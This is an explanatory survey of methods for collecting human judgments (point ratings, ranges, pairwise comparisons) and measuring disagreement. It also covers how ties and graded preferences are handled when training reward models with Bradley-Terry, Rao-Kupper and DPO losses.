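In the first test, workers judged how common 150 English verbs were. Two rounds of EASL ranked the verbs about as accurately as three separate ratings per verb. In the second test, workers placed 150 political statements on a scale from very conservative to very liberal, and four rounds of EASL matched the accuracy of six separate ratings per statement. In both cases, a project could score 50% more items with the same number of ratings. EASL also needed fewer ratings to rank ten machine translation systems.

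This efficiency is measured in ratings, not in working time. Sakaguchi and Van Durme paid the same amount per item for both methods, assuming that each item took five seconds. If people spend longer comparing five similar items than rating five separate ones, they would save less time. Like best-worst scaling, EASL is better suited to short items than to long replies.

The researchers also calculated values from only the order in which annotators had placed the items. These values ranked the items efficiently too, but were bunched towards the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 for very conservative to 100 for very liberal, earlier annotators had put "democrats are corrupt" at 0 and "the republicans are useless" at 100. The estimates based on order were 29.9 and 75.8, while EASL gave 7.4 and 91.9. Stretching the narrower range to fit the scale would not always work, because if every statement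 in a set were liberal, it would wrongly turn the least liberal ones into conservative ones.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

So far, the choice has been about how to measure the same opinion most cheaply. But the form of the question might also change the opinion that people express. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 500 pairs of replies written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of workers rated each reply separately from 1 to 7, and another group compared the replies in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers combined the answers of three people for each method and checked whether both methods favored the same reply:

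| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: first higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave different results for about 59% of the pairs. In most of these cases (45% of all pairs), one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Only 14.2% of all pairs were outright reversals, but when both methods produced a winner, they picked different ones about a third of the time. Overall agreement was 40.6%, not much better than the 33% expected by chance given how often each answer occurred.

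Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to people valuing different qualities when rating than when comparing. In one of their examples, people who compared two replies preferred the more detailed one, while people who rated the replies separately marked it down for being too dense. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which people rate dense replies higher but prefer accurate ones when comparing. The direction of any such effect is therefore unclear.

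Much of the conflict may be disagreement between people, because one group of workers rated the replies and another compared them. To measure agreement among people who all made comparisons, the researchers checked a fourth person's answers against the majority of the other three. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit given when only one side called a tie. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, was 63.1%, so they conflicted about as often as people who were all making comparisons. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since combined answers from two groups of three should agree more often than one person agrees with a group. The type of question may still have some effect, but it is probably much smaller than the 59% suggests.

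The researchers also had people rate both replies side by side, again from 1 to 7. For 58% of the pairs, the resulting preferences differed from those based on separate ratings. Seeing a second reply may change how people use the scale, or the answers may have been noisy with both methods. Having the same people rate replies both ways, and repeat some of the ratings later, would help distinguish these explanations.

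### Which question to pay for

At the speeds recorded for Goldilocks, a total of one hour of annotators' time would be enough for 15 people to give point ratings to ten short comments, for six people to give ranges, or for seven people to compare all 45 pairs. Which option is most useful depends on what the researchers want to learn.

Point ratings are usually the best choice if people already share a scale, as they do for age, or if the project only needs an average position for a large number of items. They also suit long texts, because each annotator only has to read an item once. Chen and colleagues cite simulations in which some learning algorithms gained more from cheap labels on many new items than from better labels on fewer. Those simulations concerned objective properties, where disagreement is mostly error, so the results may not apply to toxicity.

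Comparisons are a better choice when a project needs only the order of items and people can tell the items apart more easily than they can score them, as with the circles and piano notes. They work particularly well for choosing between two replies to the same prompt, since the annotator has to read both anyway. If the project also needs positions for many items, scoring several similar items together might be simpler.

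Ranges are worth the extra time if a project will use the information they give about each person's ambiguity, or if it would otherwise collect both ratings and comparisons. A project that plans to average the midpoints and discard the widths has little reason to collect ranges. The starting set of anchors also takes work to prepare, so the full Goldilocks procedure makes more sense for a scale that a project will use many times.

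Because these results vary so much between tasks, a project should run a small pilot before choosing a kind of question. It could randomly assign annotators to the different kinds, give each group the same total working time, and compare the final estimates with known values. For subjective items, which have no known values, it could split each group in half and check how closely the two halves agree. Any disagreement between the halves would show how much of the difference between the groups' results is ordinary noise, although close agreement would not prove that the answers are right.

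## Ambiguity, disagreement and the distribution of answers

In Judgment Sieve, a procedure for group judgments, Chen and Zhang use people's ranges to calculate an ambiguity score and a disagreement score for each item. They then add context to items with high ambiguity and arrange discussions of items with high disagreement.

### Two scores from the same ranges

The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges on a scale from 0 to 1. The disagreement score measures how little the ranges overlap. Wide ranges often overlap by accident, so Chen and Zhang subtract the overlap expected by chance. They reason that a randomly placed range that covers 60% of the scale should also cover about 60% of anyone else's range.

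Let w(j) be the width of annotator j's range, and o(i, j) the share of annotator i's range that lies inside it. Then

agreement(i) = the sum of [o(i, j) − w(j)] over all other annotators j

disagreement = −1 × the average of agreement(i) over all annotators

A disagreement score above zero means that the ranges overlap less than expected by chance. These are the scores for three pairs of annotators:

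| The two ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement | Distance between midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the two ranges are identical, so agreement is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and disagreement is −0.4. In the other two rows, the ranges don't overlap, so the disagreement score is the average width.

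The pair with ranges of 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1 therefore scores four times as much disagreement as the pair in the row above, although its midpoints are closer together. This has some logic, because two random ranges of width 0.4 would fail to overlap only 11% of the time, compared with 79% for two of width 0.1. A gap between wide ranges is therefore better evidence that people differ. But a manager usually wants to know how far apart people are. If one annotator is sure that a swear word makes a comment toxic and another is sure that it doesn't, they might answer 0.95 to 0.96 and 0.05 to 0.06. Their disagreement score would be 0.01, barely above chance, and the manager might never ask them to discuss the comment.

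The formula also has smaller problems. It divides by the width of each range, so it fails for someone who gives a single point, as Ruth did. It sums the agreement with every other annotator instead of averaging it, so five people who all answer 0.2 to 0.8 score −1.6, while two people who give that answer score −0.4. Its estimate of chance overlap also ignores where the ranges sit on the scale. A random range of width 0.6 has to fit on the scale, so on average it would cover 83% of the stretch from 0.2 to 0.8, not the 60% the formula gives.

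A more familiar way to separate ambiguity from disagreement is to split the variance. Chen and Zhang did not do this, so the figures here are a separate calculation. If every position in a range is equally likely, a range of width w has a variance of w²/12, and

total variance = average of w²/12 + variance of the midpoints

The first term represents ambiguity and the second represents disagreement. For the three pairs in the table, the ambiguity terms are 0.030, 0.001 and 0.013, and the disagreement terms are 0, 0.123 and 0.090. The pair with the most distant midpoints now has the most disagreement.

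This split assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that everyone means the same thing by a given position, so it would show no disagreement between Ruth and Ines. It also assumes that each person spreads probability evenly across their range. If Omar put all the probability on 2 and 6, the ends of his range, his variance would be three times as large.

### Adding context and guidelines

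Chen and Zhang tested their procedure on 50 pairs of words and 50 short Wikipedia comments. Crowd workers used the Goldilocks interface to give a range for how similar each pair was or how toxic each comment was. Each task had three conditions, with 25 workers per condition judging ten items each, so every item received about five ranges per condition.

One group saw only the items. Another also saw context, either an example sentence for each word or the message that the comment replied to. The third group saw guidelines that other workers had written after discussing the items in small groups. One guideline was to count antonyms such as "light" and "dark" as similar, and another was that condescending statements are likely to be toxic.

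The researchers then looked at the top tenth of items by each score, which means only five items at a time:

| Change from the group without help | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous items, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement over the most disputed items, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |

All four reductions were statistically significant. But context can also make an item more ambiguous. For example, workers became less sure how similar "bank" and "money" are after reading a sentence about the bank of a river. Chen and Zhang consider this desirable, because the workers had overlooked a real second meaning. Guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed word pairs but widened people's ranges, perhaps because the guidelines gave them more to think about.

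Over all 50 items, context reduced ambiguity in both tasks, while guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement. To test whether targeting context and guidelines at particular items would help, the researchers combined existing data. They used the answers with context for the most ambiguous tenth of items, the answers with guidelines for any other items in the most disputed tenth, and the original answers for the rest. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, and the largest drops were 8.7% for disagreement over words and 6.4% for the ambiguity of comments. None of these overall reductions was significant, which is unsurprising because at least 80% of the answers stayed the same.

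### Items chosen for extreme scores

Some of the improvement in the top tenth would probably have happened without any change to the task. An item's score depends partly on which five people judged it, so the highest-scoring items include some that drew unusually hesitant or divided annotators. When new people judge those items, the scores tend to fall back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose the average width is 0.30 for all items and 0.45 for the five most ambiguous. If half of the variation between items would recur with new annotators, those five would average about 0.375 the next time, a drop of 17%.

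The effect can be even larger. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced USTS, a dataset of 14,951 pairs of Chinese sentences. Four trained annotators rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5. The researchers then had 15 new annotators rate the 6,051 pairs whose ratings had a standard deviation above 0.5. The average standard deviation for these pairs fell by 45%, from 0.76 to 0.42. The new annotators may also have had more similar rating habits, so regression to the mean may not explain the whole drop. The first group's disagreement was not all chance either, since 87% of the selected pairs still had a larger spread than the average for the other pairs.

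Regression to the mean should lower the scores of extreme items in every condition of Chen and Zhang's study, but only context significantly reduced ambiguity for the most ambiguous items, and only guidelines significantly reduced disagreement over the most disputed ones. Context also reduced ambiguity across all 50 items, where regression is not a problem because nobody selected those items for their scores. The benefit of context therefore looks real, although the figures of 21% and 26% may exaggerate it. The case for guidelines is weaker because they had no measurable benefit across all the items. They might also work less well on new items, since the workers who wrote them had already discussed the items used in the test.

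Regression to the mean also affects the simulation of targeting. Replacing the most extreme answers with new ones would lower the averages even if context and guidelines did nothing. Asking a fourth group to judge the items without help would have shown how large this effect was.

### Whether wide ranges go with disagreement

In the third Goldilocks study, Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between how wide people's ranges were for an item and how much people disagreed about it. They compared the average width of each item's ranges with the width of the confidence interval around its average point rating. For both toxicity and food, each measure explained less than 1% of the variation in the other (R² < 0.01). A strong relationship would have meant that ranges add little to ordinary ratings. For example, people disagreed more about the least filling foods but did not give wider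 ranges for them. Each person may have been sure how filling the food was, even though their answers differed.

Small samples can make such a correlation look weaker than it is. Five people gave ranges for each item and ten others gave point ratings. A standard deviation from ten ratings is typically off by about 24%, and this error could be as large as the real differences between items. The widths are also noisy. In *The Psychometrics of Interval Responses*, Kloft (2026) found that the positions of people's ranges on personality scales were about as reliable as single ratings, while the widths had moderate to good reliability.

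If half of the variation in each Goldilocks measure was noise, the observed correlation would be only half as large as the true one. With 80 to 100 items, an observed correlation of 0.1 is also statistically compatible with one of 0.3, so under these assumptions the true correlation could be as high as 0.6. The result is still good evidence that width is more than another measure of disagreement, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. A study with 20 or more ranges per item could settle whether they are related by comparing the ranges' widths with the spread of their midpoints.

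### Ways to keep a group's answers

A project that wants to preserve disagreement can store the group's answers in several forms:

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of point ratings | How many people chose each rating | Each person's ambiguity |
| Stacked ranges | How many people would accept each position | Which bounds came from the same person |
| Relation distribution | The shares of "greater", "less" and "about equal" | Positions on the scale and the size of the difference |
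| Average and variance | The center and the amount of spread | The shape of the distribution |

In a histogram, Ruth, Omar and Ines would form a single bar at 4. Stacking their ranges would at least show that somebody considered 2 and 6 possible. Wagner, Miller and colleagues call this the interval agreement approach in *From Interval-Valued Data to General Type-2 Fuzzy Sets*. The height of the stack at each point is the share of ranges that include it. If two people answer 0 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 1, the stack's height is 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.5 on either side. Some earlier methods removed outlying ranges and fitted the rest to a standard shape, such as a triangle. Wagner and colleagues avoid both steps because an unusual answer may be a valid view.

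Stacking can still hide disagreement. Ranges of 0 to 1 and 0.4 to 0.6 produce the same stack as the two ranges above, but these two people agree on the midpoint and differ in how sure they are, while the other two are equally unsure and lean in opposite directions. A wide range also adds more area to the stack than a narrow one. If a developer reads the stack as a probability distribution, the least certain people will count the most, and someone who gives a single point won't count at all. Giving every range the same area would fix this, except for single points, which have no width.

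Kloft and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate one consensus range for each item instead. This is reasonable when people share knowledge about the answer, but a divided group may have no consensus to estimate.

For comparisons, the relation distribution can separate two cases that have the same average. Suppose ten people compare two chatbot replies. In one case, all ten answer "about equal". In the other, five answer "greater" and five answer "less". If "greater" counts as 1, "about equal" as 0 and "less" as −1, the average is 0 both times. The Bradley-Terry model would also give the replies equal scores in both cases if each tie counted as half a win. A developer who has to choose one reply for everyone can pick either one after the unanimous tie, but after the even split, either choice gives half the users the reply they consider worse.

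The variance distinguishes these cases, since it is 0 for the unanimous tie and 1 for the even split. With only three possible answers, the average and the variance are enough to recover all three shares. They are not enough on a seven-point scale. If 9 of 18 annotators rate a comment 2 and the other 9 rate it 6, the average is 4 and the variance is 4. Both are the same if 4 annotators choose 1, 10 choose 4 and 4 choose 7. The first group is split between two ratings with nobody in the middle, while most of the second group chose the midpoint.

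### Whether one bell curve is enough

Developers who store an average and a variance often treat the answers as a bell curve. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on the contentious pairs in USTS, which were selected for their high spread. They fitted a single bell curve to each pair's ratings, then a mixture that could contain several. The mixture described the ratings better for 83% of the 2,000 test pairs.

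This is not strong evidence of opposing camps, because a second curve carried at least a fifth of the weight in only 11.3% of the pairs. In most of the other pairs, a single curve carried nearly all the weight and the rest made minor corrections. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single bell curve doesn't fit high-disagreement items adequately, but they use one for their final labels because strong second peaks are so rare. So even among pairs chosen for their spread, most people's ratings seem to vary around one center. Questions about offensiveness may divide people more sharply, because the answers depend more on their values.

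Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a joke that Donald Trump must love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three annotators called it offensive and three called it inoffensive, with nobody choosing the middle option. Standard tests for two peaks are unreliable with so few ratings, so Zhang and Çöltekin propose a simpler measure, the Opposition Index:

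2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators who choose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. The index is 1 for the joke and 0 if everyone chooses the same part. It also works for comparisons, with "less", "about equal" and "greater" as the three parts. An even split between "greater" and "less" scores 1, a unanimous tie scores 0, and one vote for each answer scores 0.44.

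### Predicting disagreement from the text

If software could predict from a comment's wording that people would disagree about it, a project could assign more annotators to it from the start. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to do this on three datasets of ratings for offensive language, hate speech and toxicity. Some models predicted the variance of the ratings directly, while others predicted the whole distribution, from which the researchers calculated the variance. The two approaches worked about equally well. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was roughly 0.3 to 0.45.

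Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because the "actual" variance was estimated from only a few annotators per item. The correlations were highest for hate speech, the dataset with the most annotations per item (about 11, against 4 or 5 in the others). Sampling noise would produce that pattern, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

The models did worst on the most divided items. When the observed Opposition Index was close to 1, they typically predicted about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that such items were rare in the training data, and that a split may depend on the annotators' politics or experiences, which were not in the models' input. Regression to the mean is another likely reason. Some items scored near 1 by chance, so part of the shortfall would be expected even from a good model.

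### How many annotators a distribution needs

A few people can establish an average. In *SHOE* (2026), five annotators rated the similarity of human-object interactions on a scale from 0 to 4, and the standard error of the average was 0.34. The researchers considered this precise enough to tell items apart. Estimating the spread or the size of a minority takes more people, as a few standard calculations show:

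| Annotators | Standard error of the average, in standard deviations | Typical error in the standard deviation | Standard error of a 50% share | Chance of missing a view that 20% of people hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 35% | 22 points | 33% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 16% | 11 points | 1% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 7% | 5 points | Almost 0% |

The errors in the standard deviation are calculated on the assumption that ratings follow a bell curve. Five people chosen at random from an evenly split population will be unanimous about 6% of the time.

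Studies of real data give broadly similar numbers. Wang and colleagues found that the average and spread stabilized with about 15 annotators for contentious sentence pairs and four for uncontroversial ones. *Are we chasing ghosts* (2026) found that using more than 20 annotators per item did little to improve estimates of how polarized they were, although some variability remained however many took part.

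More annotators may be necessary if the same people judge many items. Someone who rates everything high affects every item they judge, so adding items doesn't average out the habit. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how to divide a budget between items and annotators per item when testing for differences in performance. For one measure of error, accounting for people's habits raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

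A project can save money by starting with a few annotators and adding more only for items whose ratings have a large spread, as Wang and colleagues did. This will miss some items that annotators disagree about, because the first few happened to agree. It also exaggerates the spread of the selected items if the project keeps the ratings it used to select them. In USTS, the average standard deviation of the contentious pairs was 0.56 with all 19 ratings, but only 0.42 with the 15 new ones. Part of that gap arises because the first four annotators tended to give higher ratings, not because of selection. A project can avoid the selection problem by calculating the spread from the new ratings alone.

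Another option is to get more information from each person. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, studied how to check whether a model's confidence in its answer to a particular item is justified. They found that asking people for a value on a scale was significantly more cost-effective than collecting many category labels for the same item. Recording disagreement still requires several annotators, because one person's precise answer doesn't show how others would answer.

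A project can find out how many answers per item its task needs by collecting many answers for a small set of items, then checking how few of them give nearly the same result. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses this design with 100 annotators per item and random subsets of as few as three.

### Whose answers the distribution represents

Collecting more answers makes a distribution more precise, but only for the kind of people who gave them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that a sample must be large enough to represent the population whose preferences the developer wants to learn. The sample also needs the right mix of people. Suppose everyone in one community finds the first of two comments more toxic, and everyone in another finds it less toxic. If 80% of the annotators come from the first community,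 the relation distribution will be 80% to 20%, even if the website's readers are evenly divided. The developer can correct this by giving the second community's answers more weight, but this requires a record of each annotator's community.

The annotators in the Goldilocks studies were all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and their ranges for toxicity might not match those of people elsewhere. Language could matter as well. Wang and colleagues compared 19 Chinese annotators' ratings of Chinese sentences with five native English speakers' ratings of the translations. When they added bilingual Chinese speakers to the English group, the two distributions became more alike, and a measure of the difference between them fell from 0.94 to 0.68 for contentious pairs. The added annotators' background might explain this, but so might the English group's growth from 5 to 20 people, since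 larger groups give steadier distributions.

### When spread is only error

One objection to keeping all this disagreement is that some of it comes from mistakes. Random clicking does less harm than misunderstood instructions. If all the careful annotators call two comments about equal but a tenth of the answers are random, the relation distribution will be about 93% "about equal" and 3% each for "greater" and "less", which is easy to tell apart from an even split. But if all annotators agree that one comment is more toxic and a fifth of them think that "greater" means "less toxic", their answers will split 80% to 20%, which looks like a minority opinion.

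Screening annotators in advance can prevent some errors. For USTS, Wang and colleagues hired people with linguistic training and practiced with them on sentence pairs whose similarity earlier annotators had agreed on. They kept only people who came within half a point of the accepted rating at least 75% of the time. A test on clear cases is less likely to exclude people for holding a minority view, but it may still favor those who use the scale in the usual way.

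Projects can also give doubtful answers less weight. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) represents each answer as a set of beliefs plus an amount of uncertainty, which together add up to 1. Suppose one annotator has a belief of 0.9 that a comment is not toxic, with 0.1 uncertainty, and another has a belief of 0.4 that it is toxic, with 0.6 uncertainty. The combined result is 0.84 for "not toxic", 0.06 for "toxic" and 0.09 uncertainty, so the more certain person largely determines the outcome. If the project trusts that person only half as much, the result changes to 0.33 for "not toxic", 0.27 for "toxic" and 0.40 uncertainty.

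In tests on simulated data, this method recovered the true distribution better than majority votes or simple shares of answers. But Vasilakes and colleagues had to simulate the annotators' confidence and reliability, because they knew of no real dataset that recorded both along with disagreement. Real people can be confident and wrong, as they were when they gave narrow but inaccurate ranges for the jar of sweets.

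Vasilakes and colleagues treat an annotator's low confidence as measurement noise and disagreement as uncertainty inherent in the item. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, treat a wide range as evidence that the item itself is ambiguous. If Chen and colleagues are right, giving uncertain annotators less weight would discard some of the information that ranges are supposed to collect. Omar has good reason to be unsure about "Oh, that's just perfect," and Ruth's certainty doesn't make her reading more likely to be correct.

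Errors are often easier to identify from patterns across items than from a single distribution. Someone who has reversed the scale will disagree with the others on nearly every clear-cut item, while someone with an unusual view of swearing will differ mainly on comments that contain it. Random clicking is unlikely to explain a split that consistently follows age or political views. These checks require keeping each person's answers under an anonymous identifier, because none of the four forms of distribution records who gave which answer.

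## Training reward models on ties, graded answers and amounts

Training adjusts a reward model's scores until they fit the annotators' answers. A formula called the loss measures how badly they fit. If an annotator chose reply A over reply B, and the model scores them r(A) and r(B), the usual loss is

−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is 0.13 when A leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when A trails by 2. If many people judge the same pair, the total loss is lowest when the predicted share of wins matches the actual share.

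The formula has no place for a tie, so a developer has to decide what to do with pairs that annotators find about equal.

### Forcing, dropping or modeling ties

Suppose the true difference between two replies is 1, and annotators answer as in the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2. Then 57.6% call the first reply better, 15.5% call it worse and 26.9% find the two about equal. The developer has three options:

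- **Force a choice.** If the undecided annotators guess at random, the first reply wins 71.0% of the time. The reward model learns a difference of ln(0.710 / 0.290), or 0.90.
- **Drop the ties.** The first reply wins 78.8% of the remaining answers, and the learned difference is 1.31.
- **Model the ties.** If the loss uses the Rao-Kupper probabilities for all three answers, the learned difference is 1.

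Modeling the ties gives the right answer here because the annotators follow the same model as the loss. Davidson's model, with ν = 1, leads to different errors:

| Treatment of ties | Learned difference if annotators follow Rao-Kupper | Learned difference if annotators follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Force a random choice | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Drop them | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Model them with the matching formula | 1.00 | 1.00 |

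Dropping ties distorts the scores in one model and only loses data in the other. Forcing a random choice when there is a tie shrinks the score difference in both.

But undecided people may not guess at random. Rao and Kupper explain ties as differences that annotators perceive but consider too small to report. If annotators chose by that small difference when forced to pick, the first reply would win 73.1% of the time, and the usual loss would recover a reward difference of exactly 1.

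*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered no "equally good" option, to encourage annotators to look harder for small differences. The same annotators had also rated each reply's helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two replies had the same rating, the annotators still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases. This looks like evidence of real but weak preferences.

But the way the researchers combined the answers weakens it. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. If everyone had guessed at random between "slightly better" and "slightly worse", this rule would have produced an overall preference for 25% of pairs with three annotators, 62.5% with four, and all pairs with five, because at least three of five guesses always match. Guessing could therefore have produced the 45.5%.

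The researchers had ruled out ties at the start, and they also removed the 22% of pairs that came out even, with an average that rounded to zero.

### Correcting old datasets

Many datasets contain only forced choices. Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out how far the learned difference, d̂, departs from the true difference, d, if annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and guess at random when undecided:

d̂ = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−d) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−d)]

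The logarithm is the bias. It always has the opposite sign to d, so it moves the difference towards zero, by at most ln[(1 + θ²) / 2θ]. That limit is 0.22 when θ is 2 and 0.96 when θ is 5.

| True difference | Learned difference, θ = 2 | Learned difference, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.15 |

Shrinking every difference by the same percentage would do little harm, since developers separately choose how strongly the language model should follow the rewards. With θ = 2, the shrinkage is close to uniform. With θ = 5, a difference of 0.5 shrinks by 44% and a difference of 3 by only 28%, so small improvements count for too little next to large ones. The formula never changes which reply scores higher.

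To correct the bias, Liu, Ge and Zhu adjust the score difference in the training loss. The adjustment needs to shrink the difference before the loss is computed, so that the model has to learn a larger one to fit the same choices. Their description is unclear about the direction of the adjustment. They compare the method to requiring a minimum margin between the scores, which shrinks the difference, but they also describe subtracting the bias, which would increase the difference because the bias is negative when the difference is positive.

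They tested the correction with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a reply by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began. With a very small model, Pythia-160M, the correction raised the share of test pairs ranked correctly from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. The larger Pythia-2.8B, trained with the correction, beat the version trained without it in 56% of decided comparisons judged by the language model Llama and 54% of those judged by Qwen.

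These gains may not come from removing the bias. The bias changes the size of differences but not their direction, so removing it should not by itself put more pairs in the right order. The setting that worked best, θ = 5, is also implausible as a description of annotators. People would declare a tie for two-thirds of equally good pairs and for 19% of pairs with a true difference of 3. When the researchers asked Llama and Qwen to find ties in the same dataset of over 160,000 pairs, Llama found 847 and Qwen found 3,553, about 2% at most.

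Liu, Ge and Zhu also used those machine-labeled ties to compare a model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss to one trained with the usual loss. The Rao-Kupper model did better as the share of ties in the training data grew. With Llama's labels, it consistently outperformed the other model once ties made up more than 20% of the data, a share the researchers reached by leaving out most of the pairs that weren't ties. They had no ties declared by people, which they name as the main limitation of the work.

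Chen, Yang and colleagues also built both tie models into DPO. For a translation task, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure. The two translations with the most different scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, made the translations worse. The versions with a tie term avoided this decline because, for a tied pair, they push the score difference towards zero instead of widening it. These results support the common practice of dropping near-equal pairs when the loss function cannot handle ties, but the experiment did not test pairs that people find hard to compare.

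### Graded answers as probabilities

Annotators who can answer "slightly better" provide more information than a choice or a tie. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert each answer to a number z between 0 and 1. On a three-step scale, "better" is 1, "same" is 0.5 and "worse" is 0. A five-step scale might use 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If d is the first reply's score minus the second's, the loss is

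−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

This is the cross-entropy loss, which reduces to the usual loss when z is 1 or 0. Values in between are soft labels, targets that give a probability instead of a single chosen answer.

For any pair, this loss is lowest when σ(d) equals the average value of z. In the example above, that average is 0.576 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.710, so the learned difference is 0.90, the same as with forced random choices. Counting a tie as 0.5 has the same effect on average as tossing a coin for it. This removes the noise of the coin tosses, which helps when data are limited, but does not remove the shrinkage.

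Liu, Pan and colleagues want the model to learn the share of people who prefer the first reply, so they would not regard this as shrinkage. They assume that the average value of z equals this share, whatever answer scale a project uses. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first reply, annotators with the three-step scale could answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, which averages 0.8. Under this assumption, they prove that finer scales make a model less prone to fitting noise in a limited dataset.

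They tested the idea on simulated answers. A large reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers drew answers from it on scales of different fineness. The five-step scale in this test used the values 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They then trained two small models and measured how often these picked the better reply on RewardBench, a separate test set:

| Training answers | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
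|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three steps | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five steps | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle answer. On new pairs from the original dataset, the differences were less than one percentage point.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend between 0% and 75% ties. With only ties, it fell below 50%, since a model can fit them perfectly by giving every reply the same score. But ties greatly reduced overconfidence. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the Gemma model's average loss on test pairs fell from 6.48 to 0.60, although its accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than two percentage points.

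### Strength is not the share of people

The simulation could not test the central assumption, because the researchers generated the answers so that their average matched the large model's probability. Real annotators report how strong their own preference is, and this can differ from how many people share it. On the scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25:

| Answers about the first reply | Share who prefer it | Average value |
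|---|---|---|
| Everyone says "slightly better" | 100% | 0.75 |
| 75% say "better" and 25% say "worse" | 75% | 0.75 |
| 60% say "slightly better" and 40% say "worse" | 60% | 0.45 |

A reward model would learn the same difference from the first two rows, although people agree completely in one and are split in the other. From the last row, it would learn to score the second reply higher even though most people prefer the first. A developer might accept that result because the minority feels more strongly, but the average then no longer estimates the share of people who prefer each reply.

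Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the reply. This gives the number a clear meaning, but annotators now have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. Someone who dislikes a reply that most people like should still call it "slightly better". A project that wants to know what share of people prefer a reply can find out more directly by asking several people.

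### Graded answers as bands of score differences

Afsharrad and colleagues treat a graded answer as indicating how much better one response is than the other. They estimate the cut-points between grades from the data, as in Agresti's analysis of typewriter ribbons. If every rater answers "slightly better", the estimated difference is therefore small, without implying that any raters disagreed.

Other methods assign a number to each grade of preference by hand. One requires the chosen reply to outscore the other by a fixed margin, such as 1 point for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better". Another counts a strong preference three times as much as a slight one. A third assigns a probability that the chosen reply is better, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "significantly better".

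Afsharrad and colleagues compared these methods on two sets of human answers with three language models and two tests, making 12 comparisons. The version with learned, symmetric cut-points had a higher overall score than all three hand-set methods in 7 of the 12. Its average score on RewardBench was 78.5%, against 76.8% for the best hand-set method, which weighted answers by strength. The advantage is enough to make learned cut-points worth trying, but it was not consistent across models.

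The researchers report a much larger improvement in the size of the model's errors. When the ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong reply higher, the gap averaged 3.83 points, compared with 0.50 for the model with cut-points. But the unit of a reward score is arbitrary, and the cut-point method penalizes large cut-points, which may have compressed all its scores. Comparing the errors with each model's typical score difference would show how much of the improvement remains after accounting for scale.

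A test of predicted strength avoids this problem. On 448 new pairs with seven possible grades, the model with cut-points predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The other models, with cut-points fitted after training, reached at best 16.1% and 48.7%.

Part of the remaining error comes from the annotators. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only moderate, at 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Keeping the annotators' three most similar answers and removing pairs with a wide spread raised this to 0.843, but selecting similar answers would raise agreement even if the annotators had answered at random.

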